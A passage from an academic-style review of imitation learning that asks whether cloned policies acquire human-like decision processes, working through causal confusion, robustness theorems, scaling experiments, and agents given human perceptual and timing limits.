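One theory can often mimic another more simply than through the back-and-forth translation, which sounds artificial. In Anderson's example, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. On the picture theory, the mind rotates a grid of filled and empty cells in small steps until the letter is upright. On a propositional theory, the mind can instead store a list of the letter's lines and angles, including one number for its tilt, and change that number in equally small steps. Under both theories, people take longer to decide when the letter is further from upright.

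Anderson concluded that researchers can use behavior to test claims about a mental representation only in combination with claims about the processes that operate on it. Parsimony and efficiency might show whether people have one mental code or several, but only decisive physiological evidence could show whether a code is pictorial.

Critics disputed how much follows from the theorem. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, accepted that Anderson had proved something but listed five fallacies in the step from the theorem to Anderson's conclusions. One is the assumption that an invertible function links the corresponding states of rival theories. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, objected to treating reaction times as just another output to reproduce. Pylyshyn argued that if two theories predicted the same times, one by plugging numbers into an equation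 and the other because the times reflect how many operations the mind performs, psychologists would prefer the second. They surely would, but that is an appeal to the better explanation, which Anderson had allowed for under the name of parsimony. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* is closer to Anderson's side. It argues that the usual evidence, including processing times and verbal reports, cannot decide between competing algorithms unless the algorithms' states correspond systematically to types of brain state. Research on mental procedures would then have to proceed together with research on the brain.

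This difficulty is smaller for imitation agents, because engineers can read and alter every number inside a neural network. Human decision processes are still as hard to observe as they were for Anderson.

The theories in Anderson's proof agree on every possible stimulus, so mistaking one for the other could never lead to a wrong prediction, even in a new situation. But two policies that agree only on a set of recordings may act differently in situations the recordings don't cover.

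### An obstacle and a light

In an exact version of the brake-light example, a driver brakes in every frame with an obstacle ahead and in no others. If the road is clear, an obstacle appears in the next frame with probability 0.01. If there is an obstacle, it leaves by the next frame with probability 0.05, whatever the car does. A dashboard light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. Two policies learn from recordings of this driver. The obstacle policy brakes when it detects an obstacle, and the light policy brakes when the light is on.

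Let *p* be the long-run share of frames with an obstacle. Obstacles must appear as often as they leave, so

$$0.01\,(1-p) = 0.05\,p, \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 16.7\%$$

The obstacle policy brakes in these frames, just as the driver does. On the recordings the light repeats the driver's braking one frame late, so the light policy also brakes in 16.7% of frames. The policies disagree only when an obstacle has just appeared or just left, which happens in a share

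$$\tfrac{5}{6}(0.01) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.05) = \tfrac{1}{60} \approx 1.7\%$$

of frames. They agree in the other 98.3%. At 20 frames a second, the light policy looks like a driver whose reactions are 50 milliseconds slower, and nobody would think much of that.

In closed loop the light shows the policy's own braking. Write *b*<sub>t</sub> for the policy's braking in frame *t* and *l*<sub>t</sub> for the state of the light, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Then *b*<sub>t</sub> = *l*<sub>t</sub> because of how the policy works, and *l*<sub>t+1</sub> = *b*<sub>t</sub> because of how the light works. If the light is off at the start, the policy does not brake, so the light stays off, so the policy does not brake in the next frame, and so on indefinitely. The car drives into the first obstacle it meets. (With the light on at the start, it would never release the brake.)

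Cloned policies usually draw their actions from probabilities instead of following a rigid rule. For a policy that sees only the light, the best predictions are a 95% chance of braking when the light is on and a 1% chance when it is off. If the policy draws its actions from these probabilities, it starts braking at random about as often as obstacles appear, and keeps braking for about as long as they last. In the long run it matches the frequency and length of the driver's braking exactly, but its braking still has no connection with the obstacles.

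| Policy | Braking on the logs | Agreement with the driver on the logs | Braking in closed loop | Obstacle frames with braking in closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle policy | 16.7% | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Light policy, fixed rule | 16.7% | 98.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Light policy, random draws | 16.7% | 96.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The closed-loop figures for random draws are long-run averages. Anyone who checked only how often and how long this policy brakes would find nothing wrong with it.

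Training favors the obstacle policy, which has a prediction loss of zero. A policy that ignored its input and always gave braking a probability of one in six would have a loss of about 0.451 per frame. Using the light alone reduces this to 0.080, which is 82% of the possible improvement. If the obstacle is a few gray pixels in the distance and the light is bright and always in the same place, a network may well learn the light first, and learning the obstacle would then reduce the loss only slightly. Measured cases of causal confusion are needed to show how often this happens in practice. The calculation proves only that a policy can match recordings almost perfectly and still fail completely on the road, and that knowing what the policy responds to can reveal whether to expect that failure.

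A supporter of the behavioral view can accept all of this. The policies already behave differently in 1.7% of recorded frames, and they would differ far more when an obstacle has been in view for a while and the light is still off, a situation that is rare in the recordings. On this view, the process matters only because it helps predict behavior that nobody has observed yet. The results of Foster and colleagues are also consistent with the view, because they count a single departure in an episode against a policy, and the light policy departs from the driver's behavior about 20 times in a one-minute drive.

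That reply is correct, and it limits the practical claim. A policy could detect the obstacle by some computation that no brain performs and still brake whenever the driver would. So could one of Anderson's mimics, or a table like Block's with an entry for every scene. To predict braking, one only needs to know that the action depends on the obstacle in the way the driver's does. One could test this for the two policies here by editing a single recorded frame to switch off the light, leaving the obstacle in place, and checking whether each policy still brakes.

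## The view that more varied data makes the processes converge

Switching off the light in a recorded frame separates the obstacle policy from the light policy. A varied enough set of recordings might separate them without an experimenter. Thousands of hours of driving will include some in which a brake light has burned out or a bag hides the dashboard. A policy that relies on the light predicts those drivers' actions badly, so training pushes it to rely on the obstacle instead. On this view, more varied recordings break more of the accidental links between cues and actions, until the policy depends on whatever the person was responding to.

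An agent's actions can depend on the same causes as a person's even if the agent doesn't perceive and compute as a person does. Two theorems are relevant to whether the causes match, but both assume far more than ordinary recordings provide.

### Why right answers require the right causes

The earlier theorem is in an appendix to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Let *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>n</sub> be features of the scene, such as the obstacle, the light and the color of the sky, and let *A* be the driver's action. A causal graph has an arrow to *A* from each feature that influences the driver. Recordings show *p*(*A* | *X*), or how often drivers brake when, for example, the light is on. The answer to an interventional question is *p*(*A* | do(*X*)), or how often the driver would brake if someone set the features by hand.

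The two can differ a lot. In the recordings, the light and the braking go together because the previous moment influences both. Setting the light by hand cuts its link to the previous moment. Any remaining connection would have to come from the light influencing the driver, which it doesn't.

Now suppose a learned model answers every interventional question as the driver would:

$$p_{\text{model}}(A \mid do(X)) = p_{\text{driver}}(A \mid do(X)) \quad \text{for all } X \text{ and } A$$

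If the model and the driver have the same probabilities, their causal graphs must also be the same. Once someone sets the features by hand, a feature is statistically independent of the action exactly when no arrow joins them. The same features are independent of the action for both the model and the driver, so both graphs have the same arrows. The proof assumes faithfulness, which rules out coincidences where an influence leaves no statistical trace. For example, a driver might brake when exactly one of two lamps is lit. If each lamp is on at random half the time, neither lamp alone helps to predict the braking, although both influence it.

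The proof is easy because its premise assumes so much. A model that meets the premise would pass any test an experimenter could run on those features, but recordings contain no interventions.

De Haan and colleagues also explain why passive recordings can fail to reveal the causes of an action. A standard method treats a feature as a cause if it still helps predict the action once the previous state and action are known. They tried this on MountainCar, a benchmark in which a program drives an underpowered car up a hill, after adding the previous action to the observation as a nuisance feature. Two real causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the next action, and the nuisance feature carried 0.65. Given the previous state and action, these figures fell to 0.013 and 0.019 for the causes and 0.027 for the nuisance feature, so the method would have found no causes. The figures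 fell because the car's state follows exactly from its previous state and action, so observing it adds almost no information. More recordings of the same kind would make these estimates more precise but would not raise the values.

The obstacle example is easier because obstacles appear and disappear at random. The 1.7% of frames in which one has just appeared or disappeared show what the driver is responding to. If the previous frame always revealed what the obstacle would do next, a policy with access to that frame could predict all the braking without using the obstacle now in view.

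### What an agent must know to cope with change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask whether an agent that copes with many changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. They describe the environment as a network of variables, each with a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes. The agent observes some of these variables and makes a decision, then receives a numerical score, called utility, that depends on the decision and the environment. The agent's regret, δ, is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best possible policy.

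The changes they consider, called shifts, alter a variable without regard to the others. A shift might fix the variable at one value, add a constant to it, or turn every yes into a no. Shifts can also be mixed, so that each occurs with a certain probability. If the agent's regret is at most δ after every shift of this kind, then its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model *P*′ of the environment's true distribution *P*:

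$$|P'(v_i \mid \text{causes of } v_i) - P(v_i \mid \text{causes of } v_i)| \le \gamma(\delta)$$

The error bound γ is zero when the regret δ is zero, and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. A perfect agent's decisions therefore determine the exact probabilities and causal graph for every variable that influences the utility. The graph recovered from an imperfect agent's decisions may omit weak causal links.

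The proof looks for the mixtures at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose a driver approaches a blind bend. Braking costs 1, and failing to brake when there is an obstacle costs 10, so it is best to brake if the chance of an obstacle is above 10%. Let *p* be the usual chance, which an observer of the driver does not know. The observer now arranges for an obstacle to be there with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the road alone, and informs the driver of this. The chance of an obstacle becomes *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. If the driver starts braking when *q* reaches 6.25%, then

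$$0.0625 + 0.9375\,p = 0.1, \qquad p = 0.04$$

The observer has learned from the driver's decisions that 4% of such bends hide an obstacle, and can repeat the procedure in artificial fog. If the driver switches at about 3.2% in fog, the chance of an obstacle there is 7%, so fog must make obstacles more likely.

Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any of these shifts. They conclude that a robust agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, meaning that one could work out from the policy anything one could work out from the model.

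The theorem applies only when the best decision depends on the state of the environment, because otherwise the agent has nothing to adapt to. The agent must also cope with shifts in all the relevant variables, including those it cannot observe. The proof assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred, but this does not weaken the result, because coping without that knowledge is harder. The theorem does not cover a negligible set of finely balanced environments.

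The result also requires that the agent's decision not change the parts of the environment that its utility depends on, which rules out most of what imitation agents do. Classifying a photograph meets this condition, but driving does not, because steering changes where the car is. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to tasks like driving, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

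Predicting what a recorded person did next meets the condition, because the prediction changes nothing in the recording. If the agent's utility is the accuracy of its predictions, an agent that predicted a driver well after every shift would need to know what makes the driver brake. How much it would need to know about the driver's mind depends on the shifts. If they affect only the road, it needs to know how road conditions lead to braking, but if they also make the driver tired, drunk or distracted, it also needs to know how those states change the braking. Recordings include some tired drivers, but not every state of mind on every kind of road.

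### The gap between causes and computation

Even complete knowledge of the causes would not guarantee a process match. Suppose a driver brakes whenever the car would reach the vehicle ahead within two seconds. The driver could find the time by estimating the distance and dividing it by the estimated closing speed, or by dividing the vehicle's apparent size by the rate at which that size is growing, which requires no estimate of distance or speed. For a distant vehicle of fixed size, the two methods give practically the same answer at any distance and speed, so varying these would not distinguish the methods, although a vehicle whose actual size increased would.

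The theorem also applies to agents that are already robust, and does not guarantee that training on varied recordings will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data are compatible with several different ones.

There is good evidence that ordinary prediction can still produce a usable model of the situation. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which a network trained only to predict legal moves in Othello developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for boards unlike any in the training data. The experiment is not evidence that the network chooses moves as a player does, because legal moves depend only on the rules and the board.

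### Does scale make cloned policies more causal?

Yue and colleagues tested the view on imitation agents directly, starting with a toy problem much like the obstacle example, but with three features of random noise alongside the obstacle and the light. They measured how causal a policy is by comparing its braking in the two cases where the obstacle and the light disagree:

$$c = \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, light off}) - \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{no obstacle, light on})$$

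A policy that brakes with probability 0.99 in the first case and 0.01 in the second has a *c* of about 4.6. A perfect policy has an infinite *c*. The randomized light policy in the previous section, which brakes with probabilities 0.01 and 0.95, has a *c* of about −4.6.

All the networks with nonlinear layers came close to the causal solution, and deeper ones did so faster. A purely linear network made no progress, even though a weighted sum of the features solves the problem. Being able to represent the causal solution was therefore not enough for a network to learn it.

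The toy result supports the view only under fairly favorable conditions. Both cases in the measure occur in the training data whenever an obstacle appears or leaves, so the frames the networks needed to learn from were rare but not missing. The networks also received the obstacle as a clean yes-or-no signal, whereas in a video game a network has to learn to detect the obstacle before it can respond to it.

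For the full-scale test, Yue and colleagues trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They used about 500 million frames from their 8,300-hour data set, and subsets as small as 30 million frames (6%). Prediction improved steadily with more data. For the largest model, each doubling of the data reduced the gap between the loss and its estimated minimum by about 15%.

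Nobody knows the true causes of a player's actions frame by frame, so the team measured something narrower. Their models receive past actions as well as images, so they too could simply copy the past ones. The causality score tests for this as follows:

1. Divide a recorded sequence into 10 equal chunks.
2. Replace each image, with probability 0.5, by an image from a different scene in the same game. Leave the sequence of past actions as it was.
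3. At the end of each chunk, compare the model's action probabilities for the original and altered sequences.
4. Add up the differences over the 10 chunks and a batch of 32 sequences.

In symbols, let *P*<sub>i,j</sub> be the model's action probabilities at the end of chunk *j* of sequence *i* with the original images, and *Q*<sub>i,j</sub> its probabilities at the same point with the altered images. Then

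$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{32} \sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathrm{KL}(P_{i,j} \,\|\, Q_{i,j})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the two are identical, so a model that ignored the images would score zero.

The score generally rose with both model size and data size, but larger models did not reliably score higher with the smallest data set. Its 30 million frames were presumably too few for extra capacity to help, although the experiment does not establish the reason.

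A higher score means that the model depends more on the images, but not necessarily in the way a person does. A policy that responded to a flicker in the corner of the screen could score well, since swapping the images would also change the flicker. No human score exists for comparison, and a person watching a video with half its frames taken from elsewhere might well try to ignore the intruding scenes.

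The score also kept rising after the models had begun to overfit their training recordings. They were using the images more but getting worse at predicting what people did in new recordings. Yue and colleagues therefore recommend considering the score together with the test loss.

The score also depends on the model's confidence. If swapping the images reverses a model's prediction from a 90% chance of jumping to 10%, the divergence is about 1.8. If the reversal is from 99% to 1%, it is about 4.5. Part of the rise with scale could therefore come from larger models being more confident. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because a model that ignores the images scores zero however confident it is.

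Larger models also played somewhat better. In a hovercraft game that the team built for testing, the average lap time fell from 41.1 seconds for the smallest model to 36.8 for the largest. In a simple shooting game, the averages were nearly the same. Human raters who did not know which model was playing counted faults in *DOOM* and *Quake*, including movement unlike a human's, such as repeating loops. They counted 9 cases of such movement in about 15 minutes of play by the largest model and 16 in about 16 minutes by the smallest. The 300-million-weight model did worse than the smallest, with 24 in about 20 minutes. These counts are small, and they measure how closely the play resembled a human's, not how closely the decision process did.

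### Unlimited data from a narrow source

Any real data set is finite, so a supporter can always suggest that the remaining shortcuts would disappear with more data. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested this by making data practically unlimited. They built OCBench, a set of 28 simulated robot-arm tasks in which a program replaces the human demonstrator. The program moves smoothly along random paths, sticks to its plans, varies its strategy, and sometimes makes a mistake and recovers. One graphics processor can generate up to 200,000 steps a second, so a policy can train on a continuous stream of new demonstrations.

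In one experiment, some policies received the arm's recent history as well as its current state. They fitted the demonstrations better than policies given only the current state, with lower loss and smaller errors in the predicted actions, but could do worse at the task. Overfitting cannot explain this, because the supply of demonstrations was unlimited. Park and Levine suggest that the policy may have learned to repeat its previous action, or that the history may give it more ways to encounter something unfamiliar when it acts on its own, but they do not choose between these explanations.

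Another experiment gave four versions of the policy the same information about the arm and the objects, and changed only the scale of the inputs. In one version, the researchers chose the scale of each number by hand, and in another they adjusted all the numbers to the same range. In the other two, they then multiplied the spatial coordinates by 0.1 or by 10. The four versions had nearly the same losses and errors on the demonstrations, but their success rates differed substantially.

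To find out why, Park and Levine had the demonstrator program make a new plan from each situation that a policy reached on its own. The distance between the policy's action and this plan tracked success better than the error on held-out demonstrations did. So the policies behaved similarly on the demonstrator's paths but differently away from them. Rescaling an input can change how readily a network learns to use it, and a policy that relies mainly on the object may generalize differently from one that relies mainly on the arm's joint angles.

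These results are a serious problem for the idea that more data alone makes processes converge. Even with unlimited demonstrations and the same information in the inputs, the choice of units affected what the policy learned to do. A supporter can fairly reply that the data were unlimited but not very varied. Park and Levine deliberately kept the demonstrations close to narrow paths, since they think human demonstrations are like that, and more demonstrations from the same program add little about what to do away from those paths. But the supporter then has to specify which variety is missing and how to collect it. The demonstrator was a program, and Park and Levine acknowledge that it does not perfectly mimic people.

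Sometimes a policy cannot learn the real cause of the demonstrator's actions because that cause is missing from its inputs. The demonstrator program's movements depend on its plan, which the current state does not fully reveal. Policies that chose one action at a time from the current state almost completely failed at two of the tasks, even with unlimited data. Policies that chose 25 actions at once did much better. When Park and Levine made the program draw up a new plan at every step, so that past plans no longer mattered, the gap between the two kinds of policy narrowed but did not close, so the hidden plan seems to be part of the problem. Human demonstrators also have plans that cameras do not record.

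### Success by following a recording

Overfitting sometimes helped in OCBench. In two tasks with fixed data sets, success generally stayed steady or improved while the loss on held-out demonstrations kept rising. In two comparisons, policies trained on 10,000 demonstrations slightly outperformed policies trained on 50,000 or 30,000 from the same source. Making the networks four times larger did not remove the difference.

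Park and Levine suggest that an overfitted policy may follow the nearest recorded trajectory more closely. That would keep it in familiar situations, where its errors are less likely to build up. They have only indirect support for this and leave the quantitative tests to later work.

If they are right, a policy can succeed by finding a similar case and doing what the demonstrator did there, instead of working out what the task requires. Such a policy is closer to Block's conversation machine than to one that gradually discovers the demonstrator's reasons, although a network would still need to have learned which cases count as similar. More recordings would then give the policy a nearer case to follow without changing how it works. People may also act by recalling similar cases, so this would not by itself prove that the process is unlike a human's. But it does mean that a policy's improving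 success is weak evidence that its process is becoming more like a human's.

### A shortcut that is the exact solution

In some systems, more data cannot remove a shortcut because the shortcut is the best possible solution to the training problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that learn from an operator's corrections. A large base model proposes an action, *a*<sub>b</sub>. When the robot goes wrong, the operator takes over and performs a different action, *a*<sub>h</sub>. A small network learns the correction *a*<sub>h</sub> − *a*<sub>b</sub>, and the robot then adds its output, Δ, to *a*<sub>b</sub>. Ideally, the small network only needs to learn how to fix the base model's mistakes.

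It seems natural to give the small network the base model's action as an input. But the error that training tries to reduce is

$$\Delta - (a_h - a_b) = (a_b + \Delta) - a_h$$

The right-hand side is the error of an ordinary cloned policy whose action is *a*<sub>b</sub> + Δ. Since the network has access to *a*<sub>b</sub>, it can output any action minus *a*<sub>b</sub>, which cancels the base model's contribution. Suppose the operator always moves the gripper 1 cm to the right in one scene. If the base model proposes 3 cm, the correct label is −2, and if it proposes 5 cm, the label is −4. The network can get both right by subtracting the proposal from 1. It still has to learn the 1 from the scene, and that 1 is the operator's whole action, not a small adjustment. Guo and colleagues conclude that this is a shortcut "which no amount of data removes".

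To fix this, they withhold the base model's action from the correction network and give it only the length of the proposed movement. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the base model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time, and adding the correction network raised this to 95.0%. When the network also received the base model's action, success fell to 40.0%. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered over the target, making small movements back and forth until time ran out.

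The theorem proves only that the problem is equivalent to plain behavioral cloning, which can work well with enough data. The cancellation remains an exact solution however much data there is, but enough corrections might make it harmless, because the network could learn the operator's full action from the scene. It did harm in the experiment because a small network had to learn that action from few examples. Still, the example shows that the inputs and the training target can determine which process a network learns, whatever the size of the data set.

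### Which shortcuts scale can remove

More data is most effective against a shortcut, such as the brake light in the toy problem, when the shortcut sometimes fails in the recordings and the agent can see the real cause. A larger data set from the same source contains more of these exceptions, even though their rate stays the same. If obstacle and light disagree in 1 frame in 60, an hour of driving at 20 frames a second contains 1,200 such frames, and a data set of 600 million frames contains 10 million. A network can memorize a few exceptions without learning the rule behind them, but this becomes harder as their number grows.

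The exceptions also have to affect the loss enough for the agent to learn them. In a *Quake* maze, the player must press three red buttons to open a door, and Yue and colleagues' agent often missed some of them. The team considers this unsurprising because leaving out a press changes the recorded behavior only slightly. The agent was much more likely to succeed when given a written instruction to press the red button.

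If the shortcut never fails in the recordings, more recordings from the same source cannot help. Suppose the brake light comes on in the same frame in which the driver brakes. The light then predicts the braking perfectly, and both policies have a loss of zero however much data there is. More varied data can give the two policies different losses. If the light is dead in 1 car in 100, the best prediction from the light alone has a loss of about 0.012 per frame, which a policy can reduce only by using the obstacle. The training signal to do so is weak, because the light still gives 97% of the possible improvement over a policy that ignores its input. Learning the rest may require a larger network and longer training.

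Some shortcuts, such as repeating the last action, fail only once the policy is acting. Filming more roads or games will not reliably expose these shortcuts if people are always in control. That requires corrections in situations the policy reaches through its own actions, as in DAgger. Such corrections made up less than 1% of the data that Yue and colleagues collected by hand.

None of this applies to a surplus, meaning accurate information that people lack. A player's mouse movements might have a slight rhythm that identifies the player, and knowing who is playing helps to predict what they will do. No player decides where to go by recognizing their own rhythm. But the rhythm would still help with prediction as the recordings became more varied, and a network could learn to use it better with more players and more hours. This would improve the network's predictions of human behavior while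 making its decision process less like a human one.

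## The view that human limits must be built in

On this view, copying what people do is not enough to produce a human-like decision process, so designers should also give the agent human limits on sight, memory and timing. For example, training will not make a network ignore the player's mouse rhythm, but a designer could remove the rhythm from the input, perhaps by blurring small movements until only what a player would notice is left.

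*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) argues that people have limited time, computation and communication, and that these limits determine which problems human minds have to solve. For example, because their time is limited, people have to learn from little data. A system without the same limits faces different problems and may well solve them differently. A related idea, computational rationality, treats behavior as the pursuit of a goal under cognitive and physical limits. If people behave about as well as their limits allow, an agent with the same goal and limits should learn to act like a person even without training on recordings of people.

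### Agents with human delays and thresholds

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, tried this in Lunar Lander. In this game, the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. To train an agent that could share the controls with a stranger, they built artificial practice partners for it. The partners learned by reinforcement learning from the game's score, without any human recordings, so they are not imitation agents.

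The limits come from a layer of software between the game and the network. Observations reach the network late, and its key presses take effect late. After a press, the agent has to wait before it can start another (the refractory period). Each of these delays is the sum of two random draws:

$$\text{delay} = N + E, \qquad N \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \sigma^2), \quad E \sim \text{Exponential with mean } \tau$$

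The bell-shaped part, *N*, keeps most delays close together, and the exponential part, *E*, makes a few of them much longer. Their sum follows an ex-Gaussian distribution, which has the same kind of skew as human reaction times. Simmons and colleagues took the typical values from research on human performance and gave each agent its own μ.

| Delay | μ | σ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | 80–110 ms | 12 ms | 30 ms |
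| Motor | 60–80 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Refractory | 120–150 ms | 20 ms | 30 ms |

Every press also has to last at least 80 ms.

The limits on perception follow Weber's law, which holds that people notice a change only if it exceeds a fixed proportion of the starting value. The agent keeps receiving the last speed it registered, *v*<sub>last</sub>, until the true speed differs from it by at least

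$$\max(0.02,\; w\,|v_{\text{last}}|), \qquad 0.07 \le w \le 0.11$$

With *w* = 0.09 and a registered speed of 0.5, the reading stays at 0.5 until the true speed rises to 0.545 or falls to 0.455. The minimum of 0.02 prevents superhuman sensitivity at very low speeds. A similar filter hides small changes in the craft's tilt, but lets smaller changes through when the craft is nearly upright, because people judge angles better near vertical.

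In a pilot test, 20 people new to the game each played ten rounds alone. Simmons and colleagues had 45 agents with the limits and 45 without play the same rounds, and described each player by 22 features of their play. They then calculated the energy distance between the groups, which is twice the average difference between members of two groups minus the average difference within each:

$$\mathcal{E}(X,Y) = 2E|X-Y| - E|X-X'| - E|Y-Y'|$$

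The agents with limits were at a distance of 4.12 from the people, and the agents without limits were at 7.41. For comparison, random halves of the human group were about 1.19 apart, with 95% of splits between 0.57 and 3.03. So the limits made the agents' play more human, but it still differed from the people's play more than we would expect another human group's to.

| Average | People | Agents with limits | Agents without limits |
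|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Share of time with no key pressed | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Time to start correcting a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Score | 77 | 109 | 286 |

Some of the agreement follows directly from the rules, which forbid very short or very frequent presses. The agreement in scores is better evidence for the view because no rule sets the score. However, people's scores varied about four times as much as those of the agents with limits.

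Of the results, the tilt corrections fit the view least well. The agents with delays corrected a tilt sooner than the agents without them, and more than twice as fast as people. The agents with delays averaged 131 ms, which is less than their combined processing and motor delays, typically at least 140 ms. So they must often have started responding before the craft reached about 6 degrees, the angle at which the timing begins. One likely reason is that the software filters the tilt but not its rate of change. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could work out the hidden angle from this rate. Reinforcement learning rewards any way around a limit that improves the score, so a designer has to find and block each one.

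It is still unclear whether such partners prepare an agent to work with people. Agents that had practiced with them did about as well with unfamiliar artificial partners as agents from the two strongest rival methods. Simmons and colleagues plan a study with 100 human players.

### Training a network on where people looked

Designers can also add human limits to behavioral cloning. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people were looking while they played 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes and drove for 71 minutes in a simulator. For each frame, the method builds a mask, *g*, that is bright around the point where the person was looking. It is also bright, more faintly, around the points where they looked shortly before and after. A second map, *m*, shows how strongly the network's image-processing layers respond to each part of the frame. Training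 then reduces

$$L = L_{\text{cloning}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } (m - g)^2$$

where λ sets how much the gaze counts. If a driver never looks at the dashboard light, the mask is dark there, and a network that responds to the light has a higher loss. The trained agent needs no gaze data when it acts.

On the ordinary games, the method improved on plain cloning's scores by an average of 13.0%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also planted a shortcut by displaying the player's previous action on the screen, and there the average gain was 27.1%. One would expect this larger gain if gaze helps a network avoid shortcuts. But gaze training did not fully solve the problem, because in 11 of the 15 games the gaze-trained agent scored lower with the shortcut than plain cloning did without it. In *Demon Attack*, for example, the shortcut lowered plain cloning's score from 734 to 263, and gaze training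 raised it only to 437.

In the driving simulator, the method improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. All these scores measure how well the agent performs, not how much it resembles a person.

The method encourages the network to use what people looked at, but the agent still receives the whole image at the same sharpness everywhere. The mask also includes places the person had not yet looked at when they acted. Two people can look at the same car, one to judge its speed and the other to check its turn signal, and no gaze mask records the difference. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say they did not design the method to stop a policy from copying past actions that it can infer from earlier frames. *Look, Focus, Act* (2025) comes closer to a real limit on sight. Its robot policy learns to imitate human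 gaze along with the actions, and it receives fine detail near the gaze point and coarser detail toward the edges, as the human retina does.

### A simulated user made of separate parts

It is harder to limit the memory or judgment of a single network, because nobody knows in advance which of its weights do the remembering. Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *COGENT*, avoid this problem by dividing a simulated computer user into modules. The language model GPT-5.4 does most of the work, but it gets a separate prompt and restricted information for each step:

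1. Perception picks out the parts of the screen this user would notice and masks the rest.
2. Retrieval recalls stored facts and procedures, and comprehension uses them to describe what the user thinks is happening, which may be wrong.
3. Control judges whether the task is finished, updates states such as frustration (a step called appraisal), and decides whether to continue, rest, ask for help or give up.
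4. Action reasoning proposes a few actions and selects one.
5. Execution finds the chosen target on the original screenshot and performs the click or key press.

A researcher can edit any of these parts. When Chi and colleagues raised the simulated user's initial frustration, it asked for help after one failed attempt to open a report instead of trying again. When they changed the colors in the perception module to imitate a form of color blindness, the simulated user first clicked a button that showed the status of each item in words. Each demonstration is one pair of runs that the team chose during development, so it doesn't show how reliably the edit has that effect.

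In a larger test, the simulator predicted the next action in recordings of people doing 100 computer tasks. It matched 59.8% of 1,208 actions exactly, compared with 53.7% for the same language model simply prompted to simulate a user. But the modular simulator makes more calls to the model for each action, which may explain some of its advantage. Chi and colleagues checked this in a second test, in which the agents carried out tasks themselves. They gave the prompted model roughly as many calls by having it propose five actions and take a majority vote. The modular simulator's mix of clicks, scrolls and typing was still closer to people's than the prompted model's was, but the order of its actions was not significantly closer. For both agents, the order of actions differed from a person's about twice as much as two people's differed from each other.

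Chi and colleagues also repeated the prediction test with one part of the system changed at a time, to see which parts matter. The full system matched 57.3% of actions in this round. It matched 58.3% when the later steps could use the whole screen instead of only what the user noticed, and 56.9% when working memory was cleared before every step. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both changes concern limits that, on this view, a designer should build in, so the result counts against it. The test of memory was mild, however, because the store of long-term memories was empty from the start and the system still received the last two screenshots and actions. Removing the simulated user's check on whether its previous action had worked did matter, lowering accuracy to 53.6%. Nearly half of the lost matches concerned the moment when the person stopped.

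The simulated states were only partly realistic. Chi and colleagues compared one simulated run of 55 tasks with reports from 42 people on seven states, including effort, frustration and sleepiness. The simulator largely reproduced the ranking of which pairs of states go together most closely (a rank correlation of 0.86), but not the strength of those links. A language model could have learned much of this pattern from the meanings of the words, since people often write about effort and frustration together. The simulator did less well at matching the links between states and behavior. When people felt more time pressure, they switched less between mouse and keyboard (a standardized coefficient of −0.135). The simulator's estimate was positive (+0.078), but too uncertain to establish any link.

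### Movements that only look human

A designer who only wants an agent to look human does not need to build in human limits. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, took a standard benchmark's recordings of people controlling a simulated robot hand and cut them into short overlapping segments, typically nine actions long. Their method, macro action quantization, trains a network to compress the segments into a small set of codes. A policy then learns by reinforcement learning which code to choose, and a decoder turns that code into nine actions that suit the current situation. The policy is trained to maximize reward, but it can only move the hand in ways learned from people.

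With the strongest learning algorithm they tried, this raised the similarity between the hand's path and people's paths from 0.10 to 0.56, on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 is as similar as people are to one another. The success rate fell from 68% to 52%. Guo, Chen and colleagues also showed 19 evaluators pairs of videos, one of a person and one of an agent. The evaluators mistook the agent for the person 39% of the time, compared with 24% without the method. A rate of 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

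*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) added a second, finer level of codes and reached 43% with 22 evaluators. The evaluators watched clips drawn from each agent's five best runs out of 25.

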